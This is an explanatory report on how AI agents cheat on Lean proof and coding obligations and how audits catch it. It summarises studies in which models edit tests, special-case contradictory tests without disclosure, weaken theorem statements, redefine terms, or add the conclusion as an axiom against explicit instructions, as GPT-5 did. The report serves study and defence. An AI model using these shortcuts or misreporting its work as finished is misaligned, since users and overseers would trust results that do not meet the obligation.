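# Cheating in AI-generated proofs and code, and the routine audits that catch it

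## Proof and code obligations, and how machines check them

AI systems now write more mathematical proofs and computer programs than anyone could read line by line, so other software does much of the checking. An *obligation* is a precisely stated task, either a theorem to prove or a program to write, whose result such a checker can accept or reject. In this field, *cheating* roughly means getting a checker to accept work that does not do the job. AI systems sometimes do this, and people who rely on checkers, which are fast and inexpensive to run, tend to assume that accepted work is finished. An *audit* guards against cheating by checking, separately from the work itself, whether an accepted result meets its obligation.

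### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a machine can check each step. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), developers first built proof assistants for mathematics in the late 1980s and 1990s, to handle long arguments and proofs with very many cases. Lean dates from 2013. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean appeals to mathematicians because they can't personally verify every earlier result their work relies on, but they can use a machine-checked proof even if it comes from a stranger.

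A proof task begins with a *statement*, the formal sentence to be proved. For example, Euclid's theorem on primes becomes "for every natural number n there is a prime p with p > n". Many statements also contain *hypotheses*, the conditions under which the conclusion is supposed to hold. "If n is even, then n² is even" has one hypothesis, that n is even, so it doesn't cover odd numbers.

The person writing the proof then applies *tactics*, small programs that each change the current list of hypotheses and remaining goals. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gives the example of a tactic that introduces a number p as the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1. In a proof of Euclid's theorem, later steps would establish that p is prime and exceeds n, since a p no larger than n would divide n! and so could not also divide n!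 + 1. Lean uses these tactics to assemble a *proof term*, a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion.

The proof term goes to the *kernel*, the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programming sense, and a proof is a value of that type. According to the online guide *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel works out the type of the proof term by fixed rules and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement. Tactics can therefore be elaborate, and even have bugs, because a faulty tactic at worst produces a term that the kernel rejects. Since the check depends almost entirely on the kernel, Lean's developers keep it small enough that outsiders can write their own version and use it to re-check exported proofs.

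Proofs also rely on *axioms*, which are claims accepted without proof. Lean supplies three standard mathematical axioms and lets users declare more, but it cannot check that a new axiom is true or consistent with the others. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter gives an example in which a user declares a falsehood as an axiom and Lean then accepts a proof that 2 = 5. Lean tracks which axioms each theorem depends on, and anyone can print the list.

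A *placeholder* marks where a proof is missing. Lean's placeholder is the word "sorry", which Lean implements as an additional axiom. An author can honestly use placeholders to lay out the plan of a long proof and fill the gaps later, but a finished proof should contain none.

### A sorting function, its specification and one test

For a program, the counterpart of a theorem's statement is a *specification*, a statement of what the program must do on every permitted input. Take this task as the running example: write a function that receives a list of natural numbers and returns a list in ascending order containing exactly the items of the input. Call the input x and the output y, so that y = sort(x), and let n be the length of y. The specification has two conditions, and both must hold for every list x:

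- Order: y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ.
- Same items: count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every number v, where count(v, y) is how often v occurs in y.

Neither condition is enough alone. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies the order condition, because an empty list has no two items out of order, and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the condition on items. *Week 9*, a set of course notes on specifications in Lean, and *Sort*, a chapter of the Software Foundations textbooks that uses Rocq, both define a correct sort by these two conditions.

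Both texts use insertion sort as their solution. The algorithm inserts a number into a sorted list by putting it before the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. To sort a list, it sets the first item aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and inserts the first item into the result. On the input [3, 1, 2], it works from the back, inserting 2 into the empty list, then 1 to give [1, 2], then 3 to give [1, 2, 3].

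That last line is also a test, which requires the function to return 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. A test suite is a collection of such pairs of inputs and expected outputs, and a program passes when its actual outputs match the expected ones. Each pair checks only one input, and there are a thousand lists of three single-digit numbers alone. A sorting function with an ordinary bug, such as dropping repeated items, would pass this test but turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2.

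More tests help, up to a point. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, put the limit in a formula. Suppose a program goes wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, and someone draws k test inputs independently at random. The program then passes all of them with probability

(1 − ε)ᵏ

If a fault shows on one input in ten thousand, the faulty program passes a thousand random tests with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, or about nine times in ten. Real test authors choose their inputs deliberately, trying the empty list, a list with repeats, or a list already in order. These choices do far better than random ones against the faults the authors have in mind, but the faults nobody thought of remain. Amrollahi and colleagues mention the binary search in Java's standard library, which found the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum.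 On very large arrays the sum overflowed, and the bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no test used an array that big.

A proof deals with every input at once. For insertion sort it goes roughly as follows. Inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list in order, since everything before the new item is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. The insertion also adds exactly one copy of that number and removes nothing. Now the empty list sorts correctly, and if the function sorts every list of length n correctly, then it sorts every list of length n + 1 correctly too, because all it does is insert one more item into a correct result. So the function sorts lists of every length, including lists far too long for anyone to test. (Where the permitted inputs are few, running the program on all of them would settle the matter as well. For most software that is out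 of the question.)

In Lean or Rocq, an author writes this argument out for the kernel to check. Languages such as Dafny leave more of it to an automatic solver. The programmer writes the specification next to the code and adds hints, such as *loop invariants* (facts that stay true each time the program goes round a loop), and the solver tries to prove the rest.

Proofs are harder to produce than tests, and a correct program may lack one simply because nobody has found it. A Lean proof is about the program as written in Lean, so trusting the compiled program also requires trusting the compiler. And a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. The *Sort* chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis on this: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The kernel cannot check whether the specification matches what the user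 wants, because that starts out as an idea in the user's head.

### One cycle of an agent's work

An *agent* is an AI model that works in steps with tools such as a file editor and a compiler. A *cycle* begins when the agent takes up an obligation and ends when the checker accepts or rejects the result, and it may include many attempts.

Yao's setup for Lean tasks is typical. The agent receives a file containing a specification, with "sorry" wherever the program or its proof is missing. At each step, the agent can search Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, for a useful result or submit text to fill the gaps. Lean compiles each submission and, if that fails, returns the error messages to the agent, which revises and resubmits. This continues until Lean verifies a submission or the agent reaches its limit on model calls (ten in some of Yao's runs, fifty in others). In the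 sorting task, an agent might write a correct insertion sort on its first try and then use its remaining calls on the proof, because Lean keeps reporting an unproved case in the argument that insertion preserves order.

The loop is much the same when tests replace proofs. The agent edits the program, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. *Visible tests* are those the agent can see while it works, and *hidden tests* are those the evaluator keeps back for later checking. Evaluators often run the checks outside the agent's workspace. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own earlier code, each step has its own verifier, which runs in a separate container on a copy of the files the agent produced. At the end of a cycle, the agent commonly also writes a report of what it did, which may be all a busy user reads.

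The checker's verdict often has a second job, as the *reward* in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call learning from test results a standard recipe for code, and give the conventional rule:

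R = 1 if the program passes every test, and R = 0 otherwise.

Theorem proving typically uses the same all-or-nothing signal, with a completed proof in place of a clean run of tests. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) instead combines the verdict on the whole proof with scores for individual tactics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built by Hubert and colleagues, loses one point for every tactic it applies until it finds a proof or runs out of time, so shorter proofs score higher.

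Developers have good reasons to reward acceptance by an automatic checker. Training needs scores for far more attempts than people could judge. A second AI model could do the judging, but Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that a learned judge only approximates correctness, and that training against it drifts toward outputs that score well without being correct. A compiler, a test suite or a kernel applies fixed rules and returns an answer without human help. The kernel looks the most attractive of these because its verdict covers all inputs, while a test suite's covers only the inputs it lists.

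In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a weight calculated only from the group's rewards. The weight is (r − μ)/σ, where r is the attempt's reward, μ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation. Say 4 of 16 sorting programs pass the tests. Then μ = 0.25 and σ ≈ 0.43, so each program that passed gets a weight of about +1.7 and each that failed gets about −0.6, and training pushes the model toward the ones that passed. If the program that drops repeated items passed, it gets the same weight as the correct insertion sort.

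### From acceptance to success

"The checker accepted it, so the job is done" is a compressed argument. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The claim the checker examined is the claim the user set.
2. The proof does not merely assume anything that needed proof.
3. The claim the user set expresses what the user meant.
4. For code, the tests stand for all the required behaviour, and the agent's report matches what the agent did.
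5. The checker's verdict is right.

When the verdict on a proof is right (5), the claim in the file follows from the proof's assumptions. None of those assumptions needed proving (2), so the claim is true. It is also the claim the user set (1), and it expresses what the user meant (3), so the user has what they wanted. For a program that only has to pass tests, a right verdict establishes only that the program passed them, and the inference from there to correct behaviour on all inputs depends entirely on premise 4.

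The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion holds whenever its premises do. So if a checker accepts work that does not do the job, at least one premise is false. Each kind of cheating makes one of the premises false, though an honest mistake can do so too.

The sorting task shows how the premises can fail separately. Suppose the user set both conditions, order and same items, but the accepted file states only the order condition. The kernel can certify a proof about a function that always returns the empty list, and premise 1 is false. Now suppose the file matches what the user set, but the user forgot to write down the condition on items. The same useless function meets the obligation as written, and premise 3 is false. The kernel cannot distinguish these cases. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the steps from an informal problem to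 a formal statement, a proof and a reported score, and explains that the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A separate check is needed to determine whether the statement is the right one.

Premise 2 fails if the file declares as an axiom that insertion preserves order, which is most of what the proof was supposed to show. Premise 4 fails if the program drops repeated items and the only test input is the list 3, 1, 2, which has no repeats. It also fails if the agent reports that all tests passed when it never ran them.

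Premise 5 is about the checker, including the software around the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks and lists what a user must still trust after the strictest one: that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that the tool comparing the proof with the original statement works, and that the sandbox in which untrusted code runs is safe. The manual also lists the assumption that the original statement was written correctly, which belongs to premise 3 and would remain even if the kernel were flawless.

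## What counts as cheating, and what is only a mistake

An agent cheats on an obligation when it hands in a result that does not meet the obligation and presents it as if it did. Both conditions are necessary. An agent that can't prove that insertion preserves order, leaves a "sorry" in the file and says so has handed in an unfinished proof, which is respectable. An agent that sorts by an unexpected method has met the obligation, as long as the method works.

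### Meeting the obligation

An obligation can restrict how the agent reaches a result, and users rarely write down all the restrictions. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, illustrates this with requests that come with identical files, including an existing proof of the theorem. Reading that proof is sensible research if the user simply wants the theorem proved, but it is cheating if the user is interviewing the agent to find out how well it proves things alone, even if the interviewer never mentioned the file.

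The count of cheats can depend heavily on which restrictions apply. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests and counted every edit to the test files as cheating, whether or not the program was correct. There were 95 such episodes. In 70 of them a separate check found the program correct, and in 10 the program was wrong but passed the edited tests. (In the other 15, the program was wrong and failed anyway, or nobody could settle whether it was correct.) Counting by outcome would therefore give 10 cheats instead of 95. Gomez prefers counting edits because experimenters can set that rule in advance and don't have to argue about which programs are correct. Under this report's definition, whether an edit is cheating depends on whether the obligation ruled out touching the tests. Of the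 70 correct programs, 24 came from runs with a written policy against editing the tests, so those edits broke the obligation. The other 46 look more like repairs, although only 3 of the 95 submissions mentioned the edit.

### Presenting the result as finished

An agent can cheat without lying. When it submits a program that passes the tests, the user will assume the program is finished unless the agent says otherwise. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on tasks in which a visible test contradicted the specification, so any passing program had to break the specification. Fifty-five runs passed, each with a special case for the contradictory test. Sonnet and Opus didn't mention the special case while working in any of their 52 runs, but when Ghosh asked for a final report, the models described it in all 55. The silence still counts as presenting the work as finished, because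 a user who never asked for a report would have received a non-compliant program with no hint of the problem. It was hardly a cover-up, though, since Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text at all.

Judging by actions alone can lead to the opposite error, counting a change as cheating even though the model disclosed it. In Ghosh's pilot with a small model, a label computed from the record of actions marked nine runs as falsely "done", but in all nine the model had reported changing the contradictory test.

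How much an agent discloses also matters. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small coding tasks with the same kind of contradiction, and recorded 467 episodes in which an agent edited the tests or bent its program to fit the bad one. The agent's report clearly explained the conflict in 142 episodes, and only mentioned the special behaviour in another 117. The definition here excuses the 142 and counts the other 325 as cheating. A mere mention shouldn't be enough, because a reader can miss what it means. One agent, whose program converted 100°C to 210°F instead of 212°F, wrote that it preserved the test suite's "explicit 100°C calibration expectation", which a busy reader would take for a feature.

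Many of the excused episodes came from the model Kimi K3, which clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 episodes and asked the team to correct the test. Ozer and Nti call this "disclosed cheating", and Phan and colleagues also count a breach even when the model discloses it. That makes sense for an evaluator measuring obedience, but a user relying on the result mainly needs to know what the model has given them.

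### Whether the agent has to know

Many people would add a third condition, that the agent knew or had been told that the shortcut wasn't allowed. The obvious reason to add it is to avoid counting honest bugs as cheating. If an agent writes a sort that accidentally drops repeated items and then reports success, it meets both conditions for cheating, yet it would be unfair to call a programmer who did this a cheat.

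Ozer and Nti's experiment gives another reason. They told agents to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and didn't say which took priority. When they added a short instruction that gave the specification priority and asked agents to report any conflict, the agents did not cheat in any of 280 further episodes. In 97% of the cheating episodes in the original runs, the agents' reasoning showed that they had recognised the contradiction, but an agent can do that without knowing which instruction the user wants it to follow.

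The extra condition of knowledge is hard to apply because developers often withhold a model's reasoning or return only a summary, and the reasoning that does appear may not mention the shortcut. The condition would therefore clear the agents that leave the least evidence of what they knew. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating by the action, as a step outside the task's scope or against its rules to reach a goal by a shortcut. The label does not necessarily imply deceptive intent.

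It seems better to set aside what the agent knew and to separate cheating from an honest bug by asking whether the defect got the work accepted. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, count an unfaithful translation into Lean as gaming only when the proof got through because of the error, so that a *faithful* translation, one that keeps the meaning of the informal task, would have failed. The same comparison works for code. If a sorting program that drops repeats still passes the tests after the bug is fixed, the bug played no part in its acceptance and is an ordinary error. But if a program has a line that returns 1, 2, 3 whenever the input is 3, 1, 2, and the test fails once that line is removed, the line was there to win acceptance. An auditor can run this comparison without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning. It leaves some cases open, because an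 honest misreading can also make a theorem easier than it should be.

### Partial results, odd solutions and the sorting task

Some solutions fall short without being bugs or tricks. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for cheating in code, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put heuristic solutions in a separate category. One example is a program that solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for all large ones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced heuristics on 20.7% of the 145 problems with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues do not call these reward hacking, since they may be a best effort. Whether a heuristic counts as cheating should depend on what the agent reports to the user. If the agent says that the program guesses on large inputs, the user has an openly partial result.

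The same benchmark contains nine problems with faulty tests. Some of these tests accept only one output when several are correct, so an agent can fail them without making a mistake.

In the sorting task, suppose an agent can't finish its proof and adds the hypothesis that the input is already sorted. The function can now return its input unchanged, and Lean accepts the proof. If the agent reports that the proof covers only sorted lists, it hasn't cheated, and the user can see that this partial result is nearly worthless. The obligation should still stay open, because a training procedure that checks only whether Lean accepts the proof would reward it as a full proof.

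If the agent says only that the proof compiles, the same file counts as cheating, even though the hypothesis is written in it. Because people use a checker to avoid reading the file, stating the hypothesis only there does not really disclose it.

Suppose the agent calls a library sort, which the task did not forbid. If the library includes a proof that its sort meets the specification, calling it is arguably the best answer available. It would be cheating only if the user had clearly wanted a new implementation, say for a programming exam, and the agent presented the library call as its own work.

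Errors in translating a claim into a formal statement are harder to judge. If the user wrote the wrong formal statement, an agent that proves it as given has followed instructions, though it should point out any gap between the statement and the intended claim that its proof relies on. If the agent wrote the statement, the agent made the error.

### A search for cheating in translation

Kim and colleagues studied that last situation. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem lists premises and a conclusion, and the model must label the conclusion true, false or uncertain. The model writes the premises in Lean as axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. Axioms that state the problem's premises are legitimate, but a model can also add an axiom that isn't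 among those premises.

In one-step generation, the model wrote the translation and the proof together, under one of three sets of instructions. The baseline let it choose its answer. A directed version told it to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another, but let it report failure. A nudged version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and removed the worked example of reporting failure. If a model proved the conclusion both true and false, either it had distorted the translation or the problem was defective.

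In two-stage generation, the model first wrote the translation with "sorry" in place of the proof. It then received that translation with instructions to add the proof and change nothing else. Each condition ran three times, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the suspicious cases.

Depending on the condition, 87 to 99% of one-step outputs compiled. The models mostly didn't add axioms to force a definite answer, though they could have. In the baseline, they answered "uncertain" in 27 to 43% of cases, and when they answered true or false, they were right 94 to 98% of the time. When told which answer to prove, they reported failure in 40 to 76% of cases.

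The judge also examined 124 compiled one-step proofs that came with wrong answers, and found the translation faithful in 95 and unfaithful in 29. A valid proof from a faithful translation shouldn't lead to a wrong answer, so many of the 95 probably reflect defective problems or mistakes by the judge. Eight of the FOLIO problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label. Under the nudge, 17 of 49 wrong answers rested on unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other conditions. The nudge may have had some effect, but the numbers are small, and Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming in one-step generation.

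In two-stage generation, by contrast, GPT-5 added axioms to the locked translation in 107 of 909 runs, despite explicit instructions not to. Of the 105 cases that the judge classified, 59 asserted the conclusion as an axiom. Others added common knowledge, invented facts, or introduced a contradiction, from which anything follows. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. On problems where it added them in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked translation. Its unfaithfulness was in the translation itself, so comparing the two stages can't reveal it.

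Both habits appeared on one problem. Its premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion is that the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule linking the host city to the Games. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, got stuck, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Its proof compiled, but it answered "uncertain", which was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its reasoning that translating the premise as a statement about the last Olympics would make the theorem trivial, then translated it that way and answered "true", which matches the answer key. By the definition used here, GPT-5 didn't cheat, because it didn't present its proof as a success. DeepSeek-R1 came much closer to cheating, even though its answer was correct.

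The null result shows that two capable models mostly took an honest way out when they had one, even under mild encouragement to do otherwise. It does not show that their translations were faithful. The search started from wrong answers, contradictory pairs of proofs and changes between stages, so only spot checks could find a bad translation that reached the right answer. The judge also missed an error in six of the 50 cases that Kim and colleagues checked by hand. Finally, the experiment offered no reward for a finished proof, and provers trained on such a reward may behave quite differently. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists nine patterns of cheating in the compiled proofs of one such prover.

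### When intent matters

An auditor who finds a proof's conclusion among its axioms removes that axiom and reopens the proof obligation. The repair is the same whether the agent planted the axiom knowingly or misread the problem and took the axiom for a premise. The file is useless either way, so waiting to establish intent would only delay the repair.

Intent matters when deciding what to do about the agent. An agent that misread one problem may have done its other work correctly, but if it knowingly planted an axiom, all its work needs to be checked again. For retraining, it also matters how the model learned to regard the shortcut. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat in training also scored worse on tests of misalignment, while models that learned to cheat under prompts that presented cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

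One simple way to investigate is to state the rule and run the task again. If the cheating stops, as it did for Ozer and Nti, unclear instructions were probably a large part of the problem. But sometimes it continues. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the end of their prompts, GPT-6 Astra's average cheating score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

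### Kinds of shortcut

Kim and colleagues sort translation errors alone into 13 types. For an audit, it is more useful to group shortcuts by which premise they break in the argument that acceptance means success. The last column gives an innocent defect that can look much the same.

| Premise that fails | Kind of shortcut | Example in the sorting task | Innocent look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The checker examined the claim the user set | Weakening the claim | Silently adding "the input is already sorted" | A slip in translation |
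| 2. The proof assumes nothing that needed proof | Hiding an assumption | Declaring as an axiom that insertion preserves order | A placeholder left in by oversight |
| 3. The claim expresses what the user meant | Using a gap in the specification without mentioning it | Returning the empty list when the specification omits "same items" | Proving a faulty statement without noticing the fault |
| 4. The tests cover the required behaviour and the report is accurate | Fitting the program to the tests, editing them, or misreporting results | Returning 1, 2, 3 only for the input 3, 1, 2 | A bug that the tests miss |
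| 5. The checker's verdict is right | Exploiting a fault in the checker or the software around it | Getting a "verified" result for a proof that the kernel never checked | An honest proof that happens to trigger the same fault |

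## Weakening the claim

An agent that can't prove the claim the user set may prove an easier one instead. A claim T′ is *weaker* than a claim T if T implies T′ but T′ does not imply T. In the sorting task, the order condition alone is weaker than the full specification, because a function that always returns the empty list satisfies the order condition but not the full specification. If an agent submits a proof of a weaker claim, premise 1 is false, because the checker examined a claim the user didn't set.

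In an audit, T′ implies T only if T follows from T′ without a separate proof of the missing part. This is stricter than implication in textbook logic, where any two true theorems imply each other because both are true.

Adding a hypothesis makes a theorem weaker because the theorem then covers fewer cases. Removing a hypothesis makes it stronger, and sometimes false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the extreme value theorem, that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set (on the real line, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. A Lean version that forgets to require a nonempty set is false, because the empty set has no points, so the kernel won't accept a proof of it. Another faulty version reverses the order of "there is a point x" and "for every point y". It then requires only that for every y some x has a value at least as high, which is always true because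 x can equal y. Requiring an accepted proof therefore stops translation errors that make a claim false, but not those that make it easy to prove.

### Five changes to the sorting theorem

An agent could add the hypothesis that x has no repeated items. The program that drops repeats then passes, because the remaining lists have no repeats. The agent could also weaken the conclusion by replacing "same items" with "same length, and every item of the output occurs in the input". A program that returns 3, 3, 3 for the input 3, 1, 2 satisfies this, and its output is in order. The agent could instead prove only a special case, such as lists of at most three items, and hand in a program that sorts the first three items and leaves the rest where they were. It could also drop "same items" altogether, as above.

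Anyone who reads the statement can see those four changes. A fifth keeps the wording but redefines one of the terms. The condition on items says that count(v, y) = count(v, x) for every number v. If the file defines count(v, y) as 1 when v occurs in y and 0 otherwise, a program that turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 meets the condition.

### Terms with a new meaning

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *statement drift* for a change to a statement or definition, made when a proof is hard, that leaves the intended claim unproved. Lu and colleagues encountered several such changes while supervising AI agents that wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to formalize a hundred-page proof in quantum complexity theory.

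In one case, the source paper describes an operator as a sum over the edges of a graph and equates it with a matrix expression. An early Lean draft defined the operator as that matrix expression. This reduced the theorem to the statement that the expression equals itself, which Lean accepts without any argument. To fix this, the agents had to start from the sum and derive the matrix expression.

Another lemma should have established that there are projectors, a special kind of matrix, close to a given measurement. The draft statement required projectors but didn't tie them to the measurement, so the proof used the 1 × 1 matrix [1] on an unrelated one-dimensional space. This is like proving that some ordered list exists when the task was to sort x. The mistake mattered in the next stage of the argument, which required projectors close to the original measurement. Later steps can expose this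 kind of mistake in an intermediate lemma, but not in the final theorem, because no later step depends on it.

A term in Lean can also mean something nobody intended. Many Lean functions return a default value outside their usual domain, so dividing by zero gives 0, as does taking the square root of a negative number. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) reports that the expression 12^(1/7) came up in an agent's work. Lean read 1/7 as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, so the seventh root of 12 (about 1.43) silently became 12⁰ = 1. This looks like an honest mistake, but a theorem containing the expression is about the wrong number.

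### Why the kernel cannot object

The kernel does not receive the user's T, so it correctly accepts a sound proof of T′. The file also shows none of the usual signs of an unfinished proof, since it contains no placeholder and its axiom list has only the standard three.

Weakening a statement can remove all its content. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests translation into Lean by altering single steps in worked solutions. In one solution, it changed the length of a line segment from the correct 13 units to 12. A faithful translation would have been false and unprovable. The model instead left out the points and the distance formula and produced the theorem 12 = 12, with a valid proof.

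Lean's error messages help agents write better statements, but also unfaithful ones that compile. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked models to translate 227 university-level statements into Lean without proving them, and counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges both rated it highly. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 were faithful. When it could see Lean's error messages and revise, it produced 203 that compiled, of which 127 were faithful. Faithful translations almost tripled, while those that compiled but were judged unfaithful rose from 9 to 76.

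When the agent also had search and a drafting tool, 198 translations compiled and the judges accepted 131. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were real mismatches. One was of a theorem about when a complex function has a logarithm. The theorem requires the function to send every loop to a loop that can shrink to a point. The agent's version of this condition did not use that loop and could be satisfied by a path that stays at one point, so it always held.

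Newer models do much better at this task. Without tools, 94% of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of the two models' translations, but a closer review by two AI models found real errors in only 4 of those. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly checking its own work. These models evidently can state a textbook theorem correctly when that is the whole task. The experiment didn't test whether they keep to the statement after failing for hours to prove it, when they have more reason to weaken it.

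Progress figures, like the kernel, can miss weakened claims. On 29 April, Lu and colleagues' project had only one explicit placeholder left, in the main theorem, but 114 of its 283 target statements and definitions were still unsettled. Some lemmas had taken the missing steps as hypotheses. When the agents restored the intended statements in May, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, which made the repair look like a setback.

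### ProofVMM's two scores

Mickus and Petkevičius built their scheme, ProofVMM, to keep proof and meaning apart. It gives each theorem two scores from 0 to 4. The score for proof closure depends on the Lean file:

- 0: there is only an informal claim.
- 1: the Lean statement compiles, but its proof has a placeholder or relies on an axiom the author added.
- 2: the theorem's own proof is complete but rests on unfinished lemmas, or falls short in certain technical ways.
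- 3: everything is complete and uses only standard axioms.
- 4: the result also meets Mathlib's standards and has passed review by its maintainers.

For the faithfulness score, an auditor compares the statement, including the definitions it uses, with the source claim and sets a cap. The cap is 4 for a faithful statement, 2 for a special case with fixed constants, and 0 for a weaker claim or one that can't be compared with the source. The score is then

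faithfulness = min(proof closure, cap),

with a further limit if the proof rests on unfinished lemmas whose own statements are unfaithful. The gap is proof closure minus faithfulness.

Their worked example is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means: for all real numbers a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0,

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2.

The proof expands (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 into a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0 and rearranges this to get √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2. A complete Lean proof of this statement scores 3 for closure and min(3, 4) = 3 for faithfulness, so the gap is 0. If an agent changes the hypotheses to a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 and proves that version instead, the closure score is still 3, but faithfulness falls to min(3, 0) = 0 and the gap is 3. The altered theorem no longer covers cases such as a = 1/4 and b = 4, where the original gives √1 = 1 ≤ 2.125.

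In this example, someone could recover most of the missing cases with a little work. Multiplying both numbers by 4 gives 1 and 16, the weaker theorem then gives 4 ≤ 8.5, and dividing by 4 gives the inequality for the original numbers. The same scaling works for any two positive numbers, and if either number is zero the inequality is obvious. But that argument isn't in the file, and the score depends on what the file proves, not on how much work remains, which could be two lines or the whole problem.

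A change can also strengthen the theorem. Lean will still accept it if a + b ≥ 0 replaces the two hypotheses, but only because Lean sets the square root of a negative number to 0 by default. With a = 10 and b = −1, for example, the product is −10 and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5. Mickus and Petkevičius flag these extra cases for the auditor because negative numbers have no real square roots.

### Ten missions and an untouched target

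Mickus and Petkevičius applied the scheme to a campaign on Prove2Me, a platform on which people and AI agents formalize mathematics together. The campaign's goal is to multiply two n-bit integers in fewer than about n log n steps. Its targets have the form n(log n)^(1−κ), where a larger κ means a faster algorithm. On 15 November 2026 the platform listed 254 of the campaign's 289 entries (88%) as proved.

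The entries belong to ten missions, each with its own main target, and five of those targets also had the status "Proved". Three of the five were faithful at full scope and scored 3 for both closure and faithfulness, though their savings are minute (the largest κ is 2⁻¹²⁹). The other two covered only fixed numerical tables where the source claim was general, so they scored 3 for closure and 2 for faithfulness. Of the five open missions, two were faithful but unfinished. The other three scored 0 for faithfulness because their targets omit five unproved assumptions that the underlying proposals rely on. This makes the targets stronger than the proposals support, which is a separate problem from weakening.

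So only three of the ten missions had a finished proof of the full claim, despite the 88%. One person made all the judgements of faithfulness, so a second auditor might judge some cases differently. The audit also relied on the platform's own checks of the proofs.

The same paper describes a session in which one of its authors guided DeepSeek V4.1 Flash toward one of the open targets, κ = 0.003287014. Over two days the model produced 21 theorems that the platform accepted: eight bounds on costs, seven rules about how a 17,926-step program executes, and six algebraic identities. None of them helped to build the multiplication machine that the target requires or to prove any of the five assumptions, and the target stayed open. Two of the theorems described the wrong object because the model had mistaken 1152, the number of coefficients of a polynomial, for the number of input vectors.

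A report of "21 theorems proved" would be misleading, because none of the 21 lemmas lay on a path to something still unproved. Mickus and Petkevičius check each lemma for this. Proving the lemmas wasn't cheating, since nobody presented them as the target, and some may be useful later.

### An audit of agent-written numerical analysis

In June 2026, Meek, Ge and colleagues reported in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* how often statements change when agents formalize whole textbooks. Their system, OpenMath, formalized in Lean a little over half of the 175 statements in J. C. Butcher's textbook on numerical methods for differential equations. They compared the result with the published output of M2F, which had formalized material in analysis, and RepoProver, which had formalized a textbook on algebraic combinatorics.

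Meek and colleagues used three measures. *Semantic correctness* is whether each Lean statement means the same as the book's. *Mathlib reuse* is the share of proofs that merely repeat a result already in the library, which was between 2 and 5% in each project. *Cross-file reuse* is how often Lean proofs cite the earlier results that the textbook's versions depend on, which was 48% of the time in OpenMath and 45% in RepoProver. A missing citation is usually harmless. In 24 of 30 that they inspected, the proof had used a Mathlib result instead.

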